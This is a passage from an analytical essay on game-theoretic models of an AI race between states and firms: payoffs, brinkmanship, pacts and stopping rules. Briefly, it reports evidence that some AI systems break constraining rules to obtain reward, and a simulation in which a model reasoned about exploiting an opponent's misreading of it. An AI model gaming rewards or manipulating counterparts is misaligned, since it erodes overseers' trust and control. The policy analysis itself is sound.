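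If *c* is above 24, the countries are in a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other. Neither gains by accelerating while the other keeps to the baseline, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual acceleration is stable too, because a country that slowed down alone would do worse.

The bottom two rows show Tan's cancellation effect. If its rival accelerates, a country does better by 24 if it accelerates too, whether *c* is 10 or 40, because it bears *c* either way. The size of the danger affects its choice only if the rival holds back. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice countries face before a race begins, and that once the race has started, each side should assume the other will accelerate.

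But Tan's payoffs also allow for restraint. When AGI is worth 50 and D is 100, a side that deploys expects −26, but if neither side ever deploys, both get 0. Each would therefore hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Tan compares only leading with following, which leaves out this possibility. His result describes what happens when the sides lack that confidence.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. Until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose each earns 5 per round if both stay at the baseline and 4 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it earns 7 and the other earns 3. With *c* at 10 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, a country that had to choose one pace for the whole race would accelerate if its rival stayed at the baseline.

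Restraint becomes possible if both countries start at the baseline and each threatens to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. By their formula, a country's expected payoff is then 105 from continued restraint and only about 91 from accelerating first. But if the chance of AGI in each round is 50%, the expected payoff is 65 from restraint and 67.5 from accelerating first. The threat is weaker because the race may end before the punishment has done much harm. Like Tan's follower that rushes out an unsafe system, countries may find restraint hardest to maintain when AGI seems close. The threat also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

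The model may overstate the benefit of speed. Abraham and colleagues mention as a limitation that fast development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress. Speed would then help less in winning the race, and smaller disasters might slow developers for a reason not included in Tan's payoffs.

### Does waiting make anyone safer?

Tan's contrast with the nuclear standoff depends on his claim that one side's decision to wait does not change the likelihood of catastrophe. Yet elsewhere in his model, AGI becomes safer the longer researchers work on safety before anyone deploys it. The probability that AGI is safe, π, equals 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time before deployment and λ is the speed at which researchers learn. If λ is 0.1 a year, π is about 50% after seven years and about 75% after fourteen. One side's restraint therefore makes everyone safer by delaying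 the first deployment, unless the rival would deploy just as soon anyway.

Polborn analyses a race in which this assumption is partly true. Each developer decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Only the least restricted technology determines whether this happens, so a developer gains no safety by being more cautious than its rival. But a developer level with its rival would add to the danger by going further, and has to weigh that danger against a better chance of winning.

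This makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. In one of Polborn's examples, two developers each value the prize at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. Suppose a developer whose technology is 10% stronger than its rival's has about a 57% chance of winning. By his formula, the chance of catastrophe is then about 7% in the safest equilibrium, where neither developer would change its choice alone. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, that chance would fall to about 0.7%. Danger can also slow the race in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

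But in Polborn's model, racing becomes reckless when small advantages are likely to decide the winner. If being 10% stronger gives a developer about a 95% chance of winning instead of 57%, the chance of catastrophe in the first example rises from 7% to about 42%. If small advantages are decisive enough, the only equilibrium is for everyone to drop all restrictions. Even in milder cases, everyone may drop them, because a developer gains nothing by being careful alone. Polborn also finds that two competitors are usually more dangerous than several, since a developer with many rivals is less likely to beat them all by pulling slightly ahead.

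Waiting could also help a country whose rival is already racing, if a second racing country would add to the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume it would not, but list this among the assumptions that others might change. Suppose the shared cost in their model is 40 if one country accelerates and 70 if both do. With the payoffs in the table, a country facing an accelerating rival would get −10 by accelerating and −4 by staying at the baseline, so it would hold back.

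Scientists in an earlier race took a shared danger into account. In 1942, some of those working on the American atomic bomb worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who wrote that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. Compton later said he would have stopped if the calculated chance had been above about three in a million, but it was slightly lower and the work continued. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that a similar worry contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb. These recollections are weak evidence, and Polborn thinks nobody could really have calculated so small a probability. Still, both men describe the danger as a factor in the decision, even though the bomb promised a decisive advantage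 in the war.

Tan's assumption remains reasonable for a government that is certain its rival will not wait. The United States may not have good reason to be certain of this about China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. It cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy and concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. China may have plans it has not made public. It may also start racing because it believes the United States is doing so, which would then make Tan's assumption true.

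### How large is the prize?

Tan also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing. The political scientist James Fearon disputes that a victory would be so complete in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He accepts that AGI could make a country much richer and its armed forces more effective, but argues that neither advantage would let it conquer a country that could still destroy its cities, or coerce that country on matters it considers vital. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

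To escape this vulnerability, the winner of the AI race would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear forces in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The target could make this harder by using decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop an enemy from smuggling small nuclear devices into the country or releasing underwater drones near its ports.

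Fearon, much like Powell, describes serious conflicts between nuclear powers as auctions in which they bid in risk. If he is right, the loser of an AI race could still resist threats to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. The winner would then face another contest in risk-taking, and its lead in AI would not guarantee success.

A smaller prize affects the two models very differently. In the RAND example with *c* at 10, if second place is worth 80 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating alone falls from 24 to 6. That is less than the shared cost, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. In Tan's model, a follower that can expect 45% of the prize still wants to lead once AGI is worth 20. Even a modest advantage is enough to make both sides race if they bear the same danger whatever they do, but only a large prize can justify racing if holding back would reduce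 the danger. Fearon's argument therefore weakens the case for a race much more if waiting would in fact reduce the danger, contrary to Tan's model.

Leaders might race for a decisive advantage even if none exists. The political scientist Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can do. A government might attack a rival's AI programme because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was impossible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes a similar point about unjustified fears in a crisis. It also criticises Fearon for giving superintelligence little weight because nobody can define it constructively, arguing that a threat that is hard to imagine may still be likely. It compares people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas trying to work out how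 humans might defeat them.

This last reply is hard to test because it appeals to abilities that nobody can describe. Fearon objects that if we allow AGI any ability consistent with the laws of physics, we can imagine endless threats with no possible defence. A government that took them all seriously could not trust anyone with such power, so it would have to try to stop AI work everywhere, including its own. An unlimited prize would therefore be a poor argument for racing.

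Fearon's argument has two limits. Countermeasures take time to build, and he accepts that a sudden lead could matter in the meantime. A country that was first to use AGI to improve its targeting might gain an advantage in a war over Taiwan, even if it could never conquer the United States or China. His argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons, not to other countries or to companies. A company could lose most of its market to a rival without any change in the nuclear balance.

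But even a company's lead may not last. Abraham and colleagues think developers who fall behind could plausibly benefit from the leader's work, and that this could outweigh the advantage of being first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites some writers who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, the winner would pay most of the cost of reaching AGI first and soon have to share much of the benefit.

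## The view that AI progress is a bargaining instrument

If a lead in AI is brief or wins little, a government needs some other reason to keep advancing despite the danger. In Schelling's theory, one such reason is bargaining power. An advance that frightens a rival into accepting terms may be worth making even if the rival catches up within a year.

No published study appears to apply Schelling's full model to the development of AI, so the case for treating AI progress itself as a bargaining threat has to be assembled from works that use parts of the model. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing language models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and brinkmanship separately, as Chicken. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) applies Schelling's ideas to language models that play out nuclear crises, where the danger is nuclear war. An online essay, *ai cooeperation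 is more possible than you think*, uses Schelling's idea of a bright line that rivals can both recognise and agree not to cross.

### Matching the theory to AI

Brinkmanship needs a disaster that neither side wants but both will risk. Loss of control over AI would qualify if leaders were willing to gamble on it, and there are reasons to think they would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats Kennedy's reported estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban crisis were between one in three and even, and argues that rational leaders may prefer a 10% chance of human extinction to a 99% chance of losing a war. If the gamble would remove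 all risk of defeat, this preference makes sense for leaders who consider extinction less than about ten times as bad as defeat.

The theory also needs steps that make disaster more likely without anyone choosing the disaster, and AI seems to fit this part well. Like the owner of Schelling's black box, a developer that trains a more capable system does not decide to lose control of it and cannot say at what point it would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites evidence that some systems already break rules meant to constrain them in order to obtain a reward. The steps may also be small. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" rather than a few that everyone can recognise.

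AI progress may be a more believable threat than sabotage, which strategists usually discuss. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will disable any rival project that comes close to dominance. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a version of this argument in which China would act against an American attempt to build superintelligence alone, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. This is also brinkmanship, but the danger comes from attacks rather than from AI progress. Mazarr finds the threat not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A government can apply pressure through AI progress just by letting its laboratories continue, without ordering an attack.

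AI progress can work as a bargaining instrument only if the rival sees the advances, finds them dangerous, and has something to concede that would end the contest. The rival can test released models, but a laboratory's internal systems may be further ahead.

### What a rival could concede

In the Cuban missile crisis, the concession was obvious because the Soviet Union could remove its missiles. An AI contest has no single equivalent, but proposals for governing AI suggest several possible concessions.

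One option is a cap on how capable AI systems may become, enforced by inspections. A key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is whether anyone could verify such a limit and whether states would accept the required monitoring. Better algorithms may also eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a cap that worked at first might stop working.

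Another is relief from American export controls on advanced chips. Washington has already loosened these several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. China could demand further relief in exchange for slowing down. But better chips would also help China advance, so relief alone would settle the dispute while leaving the danger in place or increasing it. Relief would have to come with a limit on what China did with the chips.

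A rival might instead ask for a share in control. Some writers have proposed an international agency to regulate superintelligence, or an international monopoly on advanced AI research like the one American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Finally, two sides that both want to slow down can still disagree about the terms, such as who slows first and who keeps the lead. Each would then have a reason to hold out for better terms while the danger grew.

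How much danger a side will bear depends heavily on whether its rival demands cooperation or surrender. In *Coercive Cooperation*, the engineer Eric Drexler gives stylised payoffs for two powers that can either cooperate on defensive security or seek to dominate each other. Cooperation is worth 95 to each, victory 100 and defeat −100. If disaster is as bad as defeat, the critical-risk formula implies that a side able to cooperate would accept at most a 2.5% risk of disaster for an otherwise certain victory, because victory is worth only 5 more than cooperation. A side whose only alternative was defeat would run almost any risk to avoid it. Pressure through shared danger should therefore work best when the terms are generous, and demands for surrender should mostly increase the danger.

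### Two ways to use the threat

The deterrent form of the threat is "if you race, we race". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how two firms can go slowly now because each expects a race if it doesn't. Unlike in their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, a developer that stops can start again, so the threat remains available after a pause. Danger arises whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, which improves at a steady rate.

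The threat "if you race, we race" can deter only if a race is worse for both firms than mutual restraint. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and safety research advances at half the speed of a race. If the firms kept pace with safety research, their profits would grow by 5% a year without any danger. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, racing is worse for both if its hazard is equivalent to a constant 5% a year or more. Below that, the rival would prefer a race to mutual restraint, so the threat would not deter it.

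At much higher hazards, the threat to race forever stops being credible, because at some point a firm would do better to hold back. The threat is most useful at intermediate hazards, where a race is bad enough to fear but each firm would still join in if the other started it. The threat also has to be conditional, because a country already racing as fast as it can has nothing more to threaten and can only offer to slow down.

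The compellent form of the threat is "we will continue until you accept our terms". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came close to this in 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that he wanted the United States to compete fiercely, stay ahead and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. But in his plan the pressure comes mainly from American superiority, whereas in brinkmanship it comes from a danger that the United States would share. The article also objects that he seemed to assume China would give in or be defeated with acceptable losses, and would not start a preventive war first.

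Drexler relies more directly on the shared danger. He argues that one power can press another towards cooperation by pointing to the risks of an unrestrained arms race, and he borrows Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A threat commits a side to doing something it would rather not do, such as launching a nuclear strike to defend an ally. A warning describes what will happen anyway, for instance that a country will defend itself if invaded. Drexler prefers warnings about the race because they are easier to believe and less provocative. But he does not suggest making the race more dangerous on purpose, so his proposal stops short of brinkmanship. A state that followed Schelling would speed up its programme and tell its rival what would make it slow down.

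Compellence requires an assurance that the pressure will stop if the other side concedes, which may be hard to give in AI. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, existing systems remain dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up with them. If catching up takes three years and the hazard stays at 2% a year, both firms still face a risk of nearly 6% after they stop. A concession brings less relief the longer the pressure has lasted.

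The pressure could also backfire. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. A rival that sees faster progress may read it as an attempt to win, which would give it a reason to hurry and no particular reason to negotiate.

### Ten small steps

Small steps can lead two sides to a level of danger that neither would have chosen. With the earlier payoffs of 1, 0 and −9, each side has a critical risk of 10%. These payoffs are only illustrative and leave out any benefit from an advance itself.

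One side is considering a further advance with a hazard of *h*, after which it will give way if the rival still holds firm. If *q* is the chance that the rival yields once the step has passed safely, the step is worth taking if

(1 − *h*)*q* ≥ 9*h*

A step with a 2% hazard is worth taking only if the rival has at least an 18% chance of yielding. That minimum rises to 47% for a 5% hazard and to 100% for a 10% hazard.

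Ten steps that each carry a 2% risk add up to a risk of about 18%. As a single gamble this would be a bad choice, worth 0.82 − 1.65 = −0.83 even if the rival was sure to yield at the end. But if a side thinks its rival has a 20% chance of yielding after each step, every step is worth 0.196 − 0.18 = 0.016, slightly better than giving way. A side can ignore the risk it has already survived, so the tenth step looks as attractive as the first.

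This can be rational. If the rival has a 20% chance of yielding at each step, most contests end within a few steps. A side that plans to continue until its rival yields faces a total risk of disaster of about 9%, just below its critical risk. The 18% applies only to the unlucky contests that last ten steps.

The plan becomes much more dangerous if the estimate is wrong. Against a rival that will never yield, the side passes its critical risk at the sixth step and has no reason to stop there unless it changes its mind about the rival. It should, since each refusal is evidence that the rival is stubborn. But in AI competition, the side may keep finding reasons to think that the rival will yield at the next step, such as a new government in the rival country or an accident that makes its leaders more nervous.

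The risks from the two sides' steps also add up. If each side takes five of the ten steps, neither creates a risk of more than 10% by its own actions, so each could believe it had stayed within its limit, but both face a combined risk of 18%.

### Making the other team back down first

Two people worked towards a similar idea in a 2019 exchange on an online forum. One compared the AI race to a dollar auction, in which people bid for a dollar and the runner-up also has to pay their bid. Bidders keep raising their offers a little to avoid paying for nothing, and the bids can go well past a dollar. The commenter suggested that each developer might similarly accept slightly more risk to be first, until all of them had abandoned caution.

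The other commenter replied that a developer could leave the race. Suppose one team's risk of causing a disaster has risen to 99% and its rival's to 98%. If the first team commits itself to stopping, the second no longer needs to hurry and can finish the work with a risk of about 1%. With the payoffs of 1, 0 and −9, stopping would be worth −0.09 to the first team, and carrying on would be worth about −8.9. The commenter assumed that both teams know the risks, but not that they coordinate, and mentioned as a related case OpenAI's charter, which promised that the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did, and would help that project instead.

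The first commenter accepted that developers could de-escalate, but pointed out that this made the race more like Chicken. Each team would want to force the other to back down first, because the remaining team would get the prize. This comes close to the bargaining view. As the race becomes more dangerous, a team gains more if its rival stops, and the rival has more to fear from continuing.

The argument depends on the second team becoming careful once it is alone. If it carried on with a risk of 98%, stopping would be worth about −8.8 to the first team, hardly better than racing. A side that wants its rival to concede must therefore convince the rival that the race is very dangerous and that the winner will slow down afterwards, and a reputation for recklessness makes the second claim harder to believe even though it supports the first.

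### A pact that depends on the ability to race

A rival that backs down also loses some bargaining power, because it falls further behind. It may refuse a good offer if it expects the other side to break the deal later. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact that could avoid this problem.

In Stafford and Trager's model, two states begin with different amounts of AI knowledge. In each period a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery or cause a failure that harms both states. Any new discovery at the frontier may be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and does lasting harm to the loser. The leader can also give the laggard some of its older discoveries. Stafford and Trager count relaxing export controls as one way to do this.

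Under the pact, the laggard does no research, and the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader keeps a discovery to itself or the laggard starts its own research, the pact ends permanently and they go back to competing. While it lasts, the leader is sure to be first to transformative AI, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

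Cash payments may not keep the laggard out of the race the way shared technology can. If the leader paid the laggard to stay out, the gap between them would grow until the laggard was no longer worth paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing shortly before the payments stopped. The leader would foresee that and stop paying earlier still, and by the same reasoning the agreement could fail before it began. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal. Stafford and Trager find that ongoing payments unravel when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. In some other cases, payments work and technology sharing does not.

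The pact can also fail because the gap is too small or too large. In one of their examples, a state's research lowers each side's expected payoff by 0.25 per period through failures, and coming first instead of second is worth 5 per period. The pact holds if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to stop sharing. Withholding a single discovery permanently raises the leader's payoff by 0.45 per period, while the laggard's research would lower the leader's expected payoff by 0.25 per period only until the race ended and would be unlikely to put the laggard ahead.

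If coming first is worth only 2 per period, no gap can sustain the pact in this example, because the leader does not fear a race enough to give something up to avoid it. Making first place more valuable can therefore make the pact easier to sustain, whereas in models of a race for a prize, a larger prize makes restraint harder. The pact also becomes impossible if ordinary advances in AI are too valuable, because the leader then gains too much by withholding them and the laggard gains too much by pursuing its own.

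Schelling's logic is clearest when the laggard is too far behind to win. The leader has almost no reason to fear defeat, but the laggard's research could still cause failures that harm both. If that harm is large enough compared with the benefits of ordinary advances, the leader will share technology just to prevent it. The laggard gets this concession because it can add to a danger that both face. This is not brinkmanship in the strict sense, since the laggard would do the research for its own benefit if there were no pact.

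Secrecy weakens the pact but does not always destroy it. If the laggard can do research in secret, it sometimes gains by cheating, but a failure would expose the cheating. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the laggard can demand one at regular intervals instead. The leader may then have bad luck and run out of discoveries to share, and the laggard will end the pact because it cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

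Stafford and Trager see a similar bargain in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An American intelligence estimate of 1958 had judged several countries capable of building nuclear weapons within a decade. Some of these countries insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up the option of building weapons, and the superpowers added guarantees of that access to their draft. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was meant as such a trade, since the United States was not committed to helping members and helped some countries that had not joined. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was still essential to winning over the countries that had to give up the weapons option.

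The treaty shows that an ability to build something dangerous can be worth concessions, but it is weaker evidence about loss of control. In the model, a failure lowers each side's payoff by a fixed amount and the game continues, so a state that breaks the pact still faces punishment. A loss of control might leave no one to punish a violation or benefit from a pact.

### What the view predicts

If AI progress is a bargaining instrument, we should expect governments to sometimes time advances to negotiations. They might hurry a system out before a summit or offer to hold one back in exchange for something, whereas a state that was only racing would release or deploy a system when it was ready. A release close to a summit would be weak evidence of bargaining, because if a major model appears every few weeks, one will appear near almost any summit. A record of officials changing a schedule because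 of the talks would be better evidence.

The view also predicts public displays of risk tolerance. A developer racing for a prize has reason to play down the danger, since alarm could bring regulation at home. A state that wanted both sides to stop would try to look restrained. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses such signals by inverting earlier games about resolve, so that a state tries to show its rival that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. A state practising brinkmanship would instead want its rival to believe that it had seen the danger and would carry on anyway. Loosening safety rules would not be enough to show this, because a state might loosen them only to move faster. The rival would have to see the display and be told what would make the state stop.

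Such displays may be less effective than they look. In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, Google's Gemini model reasoned after an accidental escalation that its opponent probably now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and that it could exploit this. But its erratic play also created distrust, and it did worse than Anthropic's Claude, which managed its signals more carefully. Language models in a game are a poor guide to governments, but the result fits the difficulty in the 2019 exchange that a reckless-looking side is also hard to trust with the prize.

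Finally, the more frightened side should make the larger concessions, even if it is the stronger one. A side may be more frightened because it has more at stake or because it believes the danger is greater. Suppose two governments have the same payoffs of 1, 0 and −9, and each thinks its rival has a 30% chance of yielding after the next step. If one believes the step carries a 2% hazard and the other believes it carries a 5% hazard, the first goes ahead and the second gives way. The first government then gets its terms, whether or not its estimate is right.

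Neither of the other views predicts this pattern. If rivals are willing to stop together, they should accept roughly matching limits once each can see what the other is doing. In Tan's race, a side that became more afraid would have no reason to give way, and might speed up if it thought its own AI was safer. An accident that alarmed one government much more than the other would therefore be a useful test. If the bargaining view is right, the alarmed government should soon offer something it had refused before, such as chips, inspections or a share in control, and the calmer one should ask for more.

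## The view that rivals would stop together if they could

The third view predicts that each side will match the other's restraint because it assumes both want to end the danger. Once the danger is large enough compared with the gain from further progress, each would rather stop if the other does too, so the problem is coordination.

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask why such firms might still fail to stop.

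### Why one firm's stop brings the other to a halt

In their model, each of two identical firms advances at the same fixed speed until it decides to stop, after which it cannot start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Only the leader's progress creates the risk of disaster, so once both firms have stopped, they keep earning safely from what they have already built.

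A firm compares the rate at which a further advance would raise its profits if its rival stood still with the hazard, which is the rate at which it risks losing all its future profits. The ceiling is the point at which the hazard rises to equal the rate of gain. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the technology never goes past the ceiling.

The proof works backwards. Suppose both firms have reached the ceiling and A stops. B sees this and knows that A will stay where it is. The hazard is now at least as high as B's gain from going further, so B stops as well. A can work this out in advance, so it knows that stopping will end the race. A's best outcome from carrying on would be to pull ahead while B stood still, and past the ceiling even that is worth less than stopping. A therefore stops, without either firm having to threaten or promise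 anything.

The model also has a floor, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Further progress in the model is at least as valuable to a firm when its rival is more advanced, so the last firm to stop goes at least as far as the floor. The two firms cannot plan to stop at the same moment before the ceiling, because each would gain by letting the other stop and then moving ahead alone. They either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times before it.

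### A contest worked through in numbers

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a prize that grows as they advance. A firm's own progress enlarges its prize at a rate β, and γ measures how strongly a technological lead shifts the shares. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ. Suppose β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, with time measured in years. These values are illustrative and not based on measurements of AI.

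When the firms are level, a small advance raises a firm's profits at a rate of β + γ/2, or 0.8. Of this, 0.3 comes from the larger prize and 0.5 from the larger share. The ceiling is where the hazard reaches the same level:

0.2e^(0.4t) = 0.8, so t = ln 4/0.4 ≈ 3.47

For the floor, the rival is still at the starting line, and the gain in share shrinks as the firm takes over the market:

0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1) = 0.2e^(0.4t), so t ≈ 1.91

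The chance of disaster by time *t* is 1 − exp[−0.5(e^(0.4t) − 1)], which is about 44% at the floor and 78% at the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh also compute an equilibrium in which one designated firm stops first. With these values, both firms would continue to the ceiling and run a 78% risk of disaster, even though they are rational and can see each other perfectly.

Both firms would have preferred to stop much sooner. With a discount rate of 10% a year, stopping together at the ceiling is worth about 7.3 times a firm's initial annual profit, while never starting the race would be worth 10 times that profit. The best time to stop together is after about one year, which carries a 22% chance of disaster and is worth about 10.5 times the initial profit. The firms cannot keep to that stopping point because each would carry on if the other stopped. Being able to observe each other prevents them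 only from racing for ever, which would be worth about 3.3 times the initial profit and would end in certain disaster.

The 78% is so high partly because the firms care only about their profits. If a firm considered disaster twice as bad as losing all its future profits, it would stop when the hazard reached 0.4, after about 1.7 years, with a 39% chance of disaster. Weaker competition would also lower the risk. If a lead did not shift the shares, the firms would stop after one year, which is also the best point for both.

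These results depend on the danger ending when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that remains after both firms stop, as it might if existing AI systems stayed dangerous. A firm would then bear the current hazard whether it stopped or not, so its only reason to stop would be to prevent the hazard from increasing. It would stop only if the gain from advancing fell below λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard grows and *r* is the discount rate. In the example this fraction never exceeds 0.4, while the gain stays at 0.8, so there is no longer a ceiling. A higher steady hazard would even prolong the race, because the firms would have less of a future to protect.

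They also suspect that stopping first could backfire if the second firm's technology added to the danger. By stopping, one firm would make the race safer for the other, which might then stay in it longer.

### When news of a stop arrives late

A firm may not learn immediately that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a random delay. During the delay, the firm that has stopped falls behind and remains exposed to danger, because its rival is still advancing.

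Their example for this case uses a constant hazard rate of 100% a year, which means about a 63% chance of disaster within a year. A firm's profits grow by 50% a year through its own progress and shrink by 25% a year through its rival's, and the discount rate is again 10%. Both firms would like to stop immediately. In multiples of current annual profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, and racing forever is worth about 1.2. Stopping first is worth 4.7 if the rival takes a year on average to find out, but only 1.2 if it takes 15 years.

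If the average lag exceeds 15 years, neither firm gains by stopping first against a rival that will race until it hears the news. Racing for ever is then an equilibrium, although the firms could still stop together. The limit is this long because the race is so deadly. With a lower hazard of 55% a year, it would be six years.

If news travels faster than this, the race always ends, but it becomes a war of attrition, in which continuing hurts both firms and each wants the other to stop first. The firm that stops second advances a little longer while its rival stands still. If news takes about five weeks to arrive, stopping after hearing that the rival has stopped is worth about 0.6 of a year's profit more than stopping first. But while both keep racing, each firm loses value at a rate of about seven years' profit per year, so holding out makes sense only for a firm that expects its rival to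 stop within about a month. In general, the shorter the lag, the less the firms can be expected to overshoot the ceiling.

In this war of attrition, as in brinkmanship, both sides stay in danger while each hopes the other will give way. In Powell's models too, a side decides at each moment whether another step is worth the risk. But here the danger is a by-product of waiting. Neither firm adds to it to frighten the other, and each wants only for the other to stop first. The winner also gains little, because it stops as soon as it learns that it has won. In brinkmanship the winner gets whatever was in dispute, so holding out for much longer may be worthwhile.

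A state practising brinkmanship wants to look willing to continue, while a firm that has stopped wants its rival to know as soon as possible. A laboratory that halted a training run and invited its competitors to check that it had stopped would be trying to coordinate, but if it threatened to resume unless they accepted its terms, it would be bargaining through risk.

Secrecy about unreleased models creates a related problem. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms pause and resume, and assumes that a firm's models stay hidden for a fixed period before deployment. A firm that has agreed to keep pace with safety research can then speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts.

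As an invented example, suppose racing would raise a firm's profits by 30% a year through its own progress and lower them by 20% through its rival's. Suppose also that safety research advances half as fast as capabilities do in a race, and that the discount rate is 15%. By their formula, if the hazard is 10% a year whenever capabilities are ahead of safety research, the firms can sustain restraint as long as models stay hidden for less than about 5.8 years. At a hazard of 6%, the limit is one year. Below 5%, the firms can't sustain restraint even if models are revealed immediately, and at 15% or more they can sustain it however long models stay hidden.

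Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may benefit from letting outsiders such as METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, observe their internal progress. But their model assumes that a system is dangerous only once deployed. If a laboratory could lose control of a system before release, secrecy would hide that danger as well as the laboratory's lead.

### Rivals that may never stop

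A firm that sees no sign of its rival stopping may wonder whether the rival ever will. In the last part of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be "crazy", meaning that it never stops, whatever happens. A government that saw no danger in AI would behave the same way. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

The firms can coordinate by stopping together at a time they both expect, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Stopping first usually takes more trust, because even if its rival is rational, the firm has to wait for the rival to learn that it has stopped.

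If detection takes two years on average and the other figures are the same as before, including a hazard of 100% a year, trust falls into three zones.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once or race for ever, depending on what each expects |
| Above about 17% | Rational firms may stop at once, and the chance that they race for ever is limited |

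In the high-trust zone, the upper limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust grows. If each firm thinks there is an even chance that its rival is rational, that probability is below 5%.

These thresholds are low only because the assumed race is so dangerous that even a small chance of ending it is very valuable. If the hazard were 60% a year instead of 100%, the middle zone would disappear, and both firms would always race to disaster unless each thought its rival was at least 38% likely to be rational. Rivals who face a moderate danger may therefore need more trust to stop than rivals who face an extreme one.

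Firms that learn sooner whether a rival has stopped can become less willing to stop themselves, unless the news arrives fast enough. Suppose trust is about 8% and the hazard is again 100%. If the average lag in this news is three years, rational firms may still stop together. If the lag falls below about 2.3 years, they cannot, because each prefers to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag falls below about seven months, because a rational rival will then follow soon enough.

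Better monitoring can therefore do harm if it is good enough to encourage firms to wait for proof but too slow for the firm that moves first to benefit. It also cannot entirely replace trust. Even with instant news, the firms in this example race to disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 5% chance that its rival is rational.

Partial monitoring does harm here only within a narrow range of beliefs, and the firms involved could otherwise have stopped on an agreed date without checking on each other. This harm is a weaker reason to oppose monitoring where no such date exists. It also suggests that an agreement should specify when both sides stop, so that neither waits for the other.

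### Why danger slows this race but not Tan's

In *Racing to Ruin*, rivals stop earlier when the danger is greater. If the hazard in the contest example started at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ceiling would fall from 3.47 years to 1.73, and the chance of disaster at the ceiling would fall from 78% to 63%. In Tan's race, by contrast, a worse disaster does not delay deployment.

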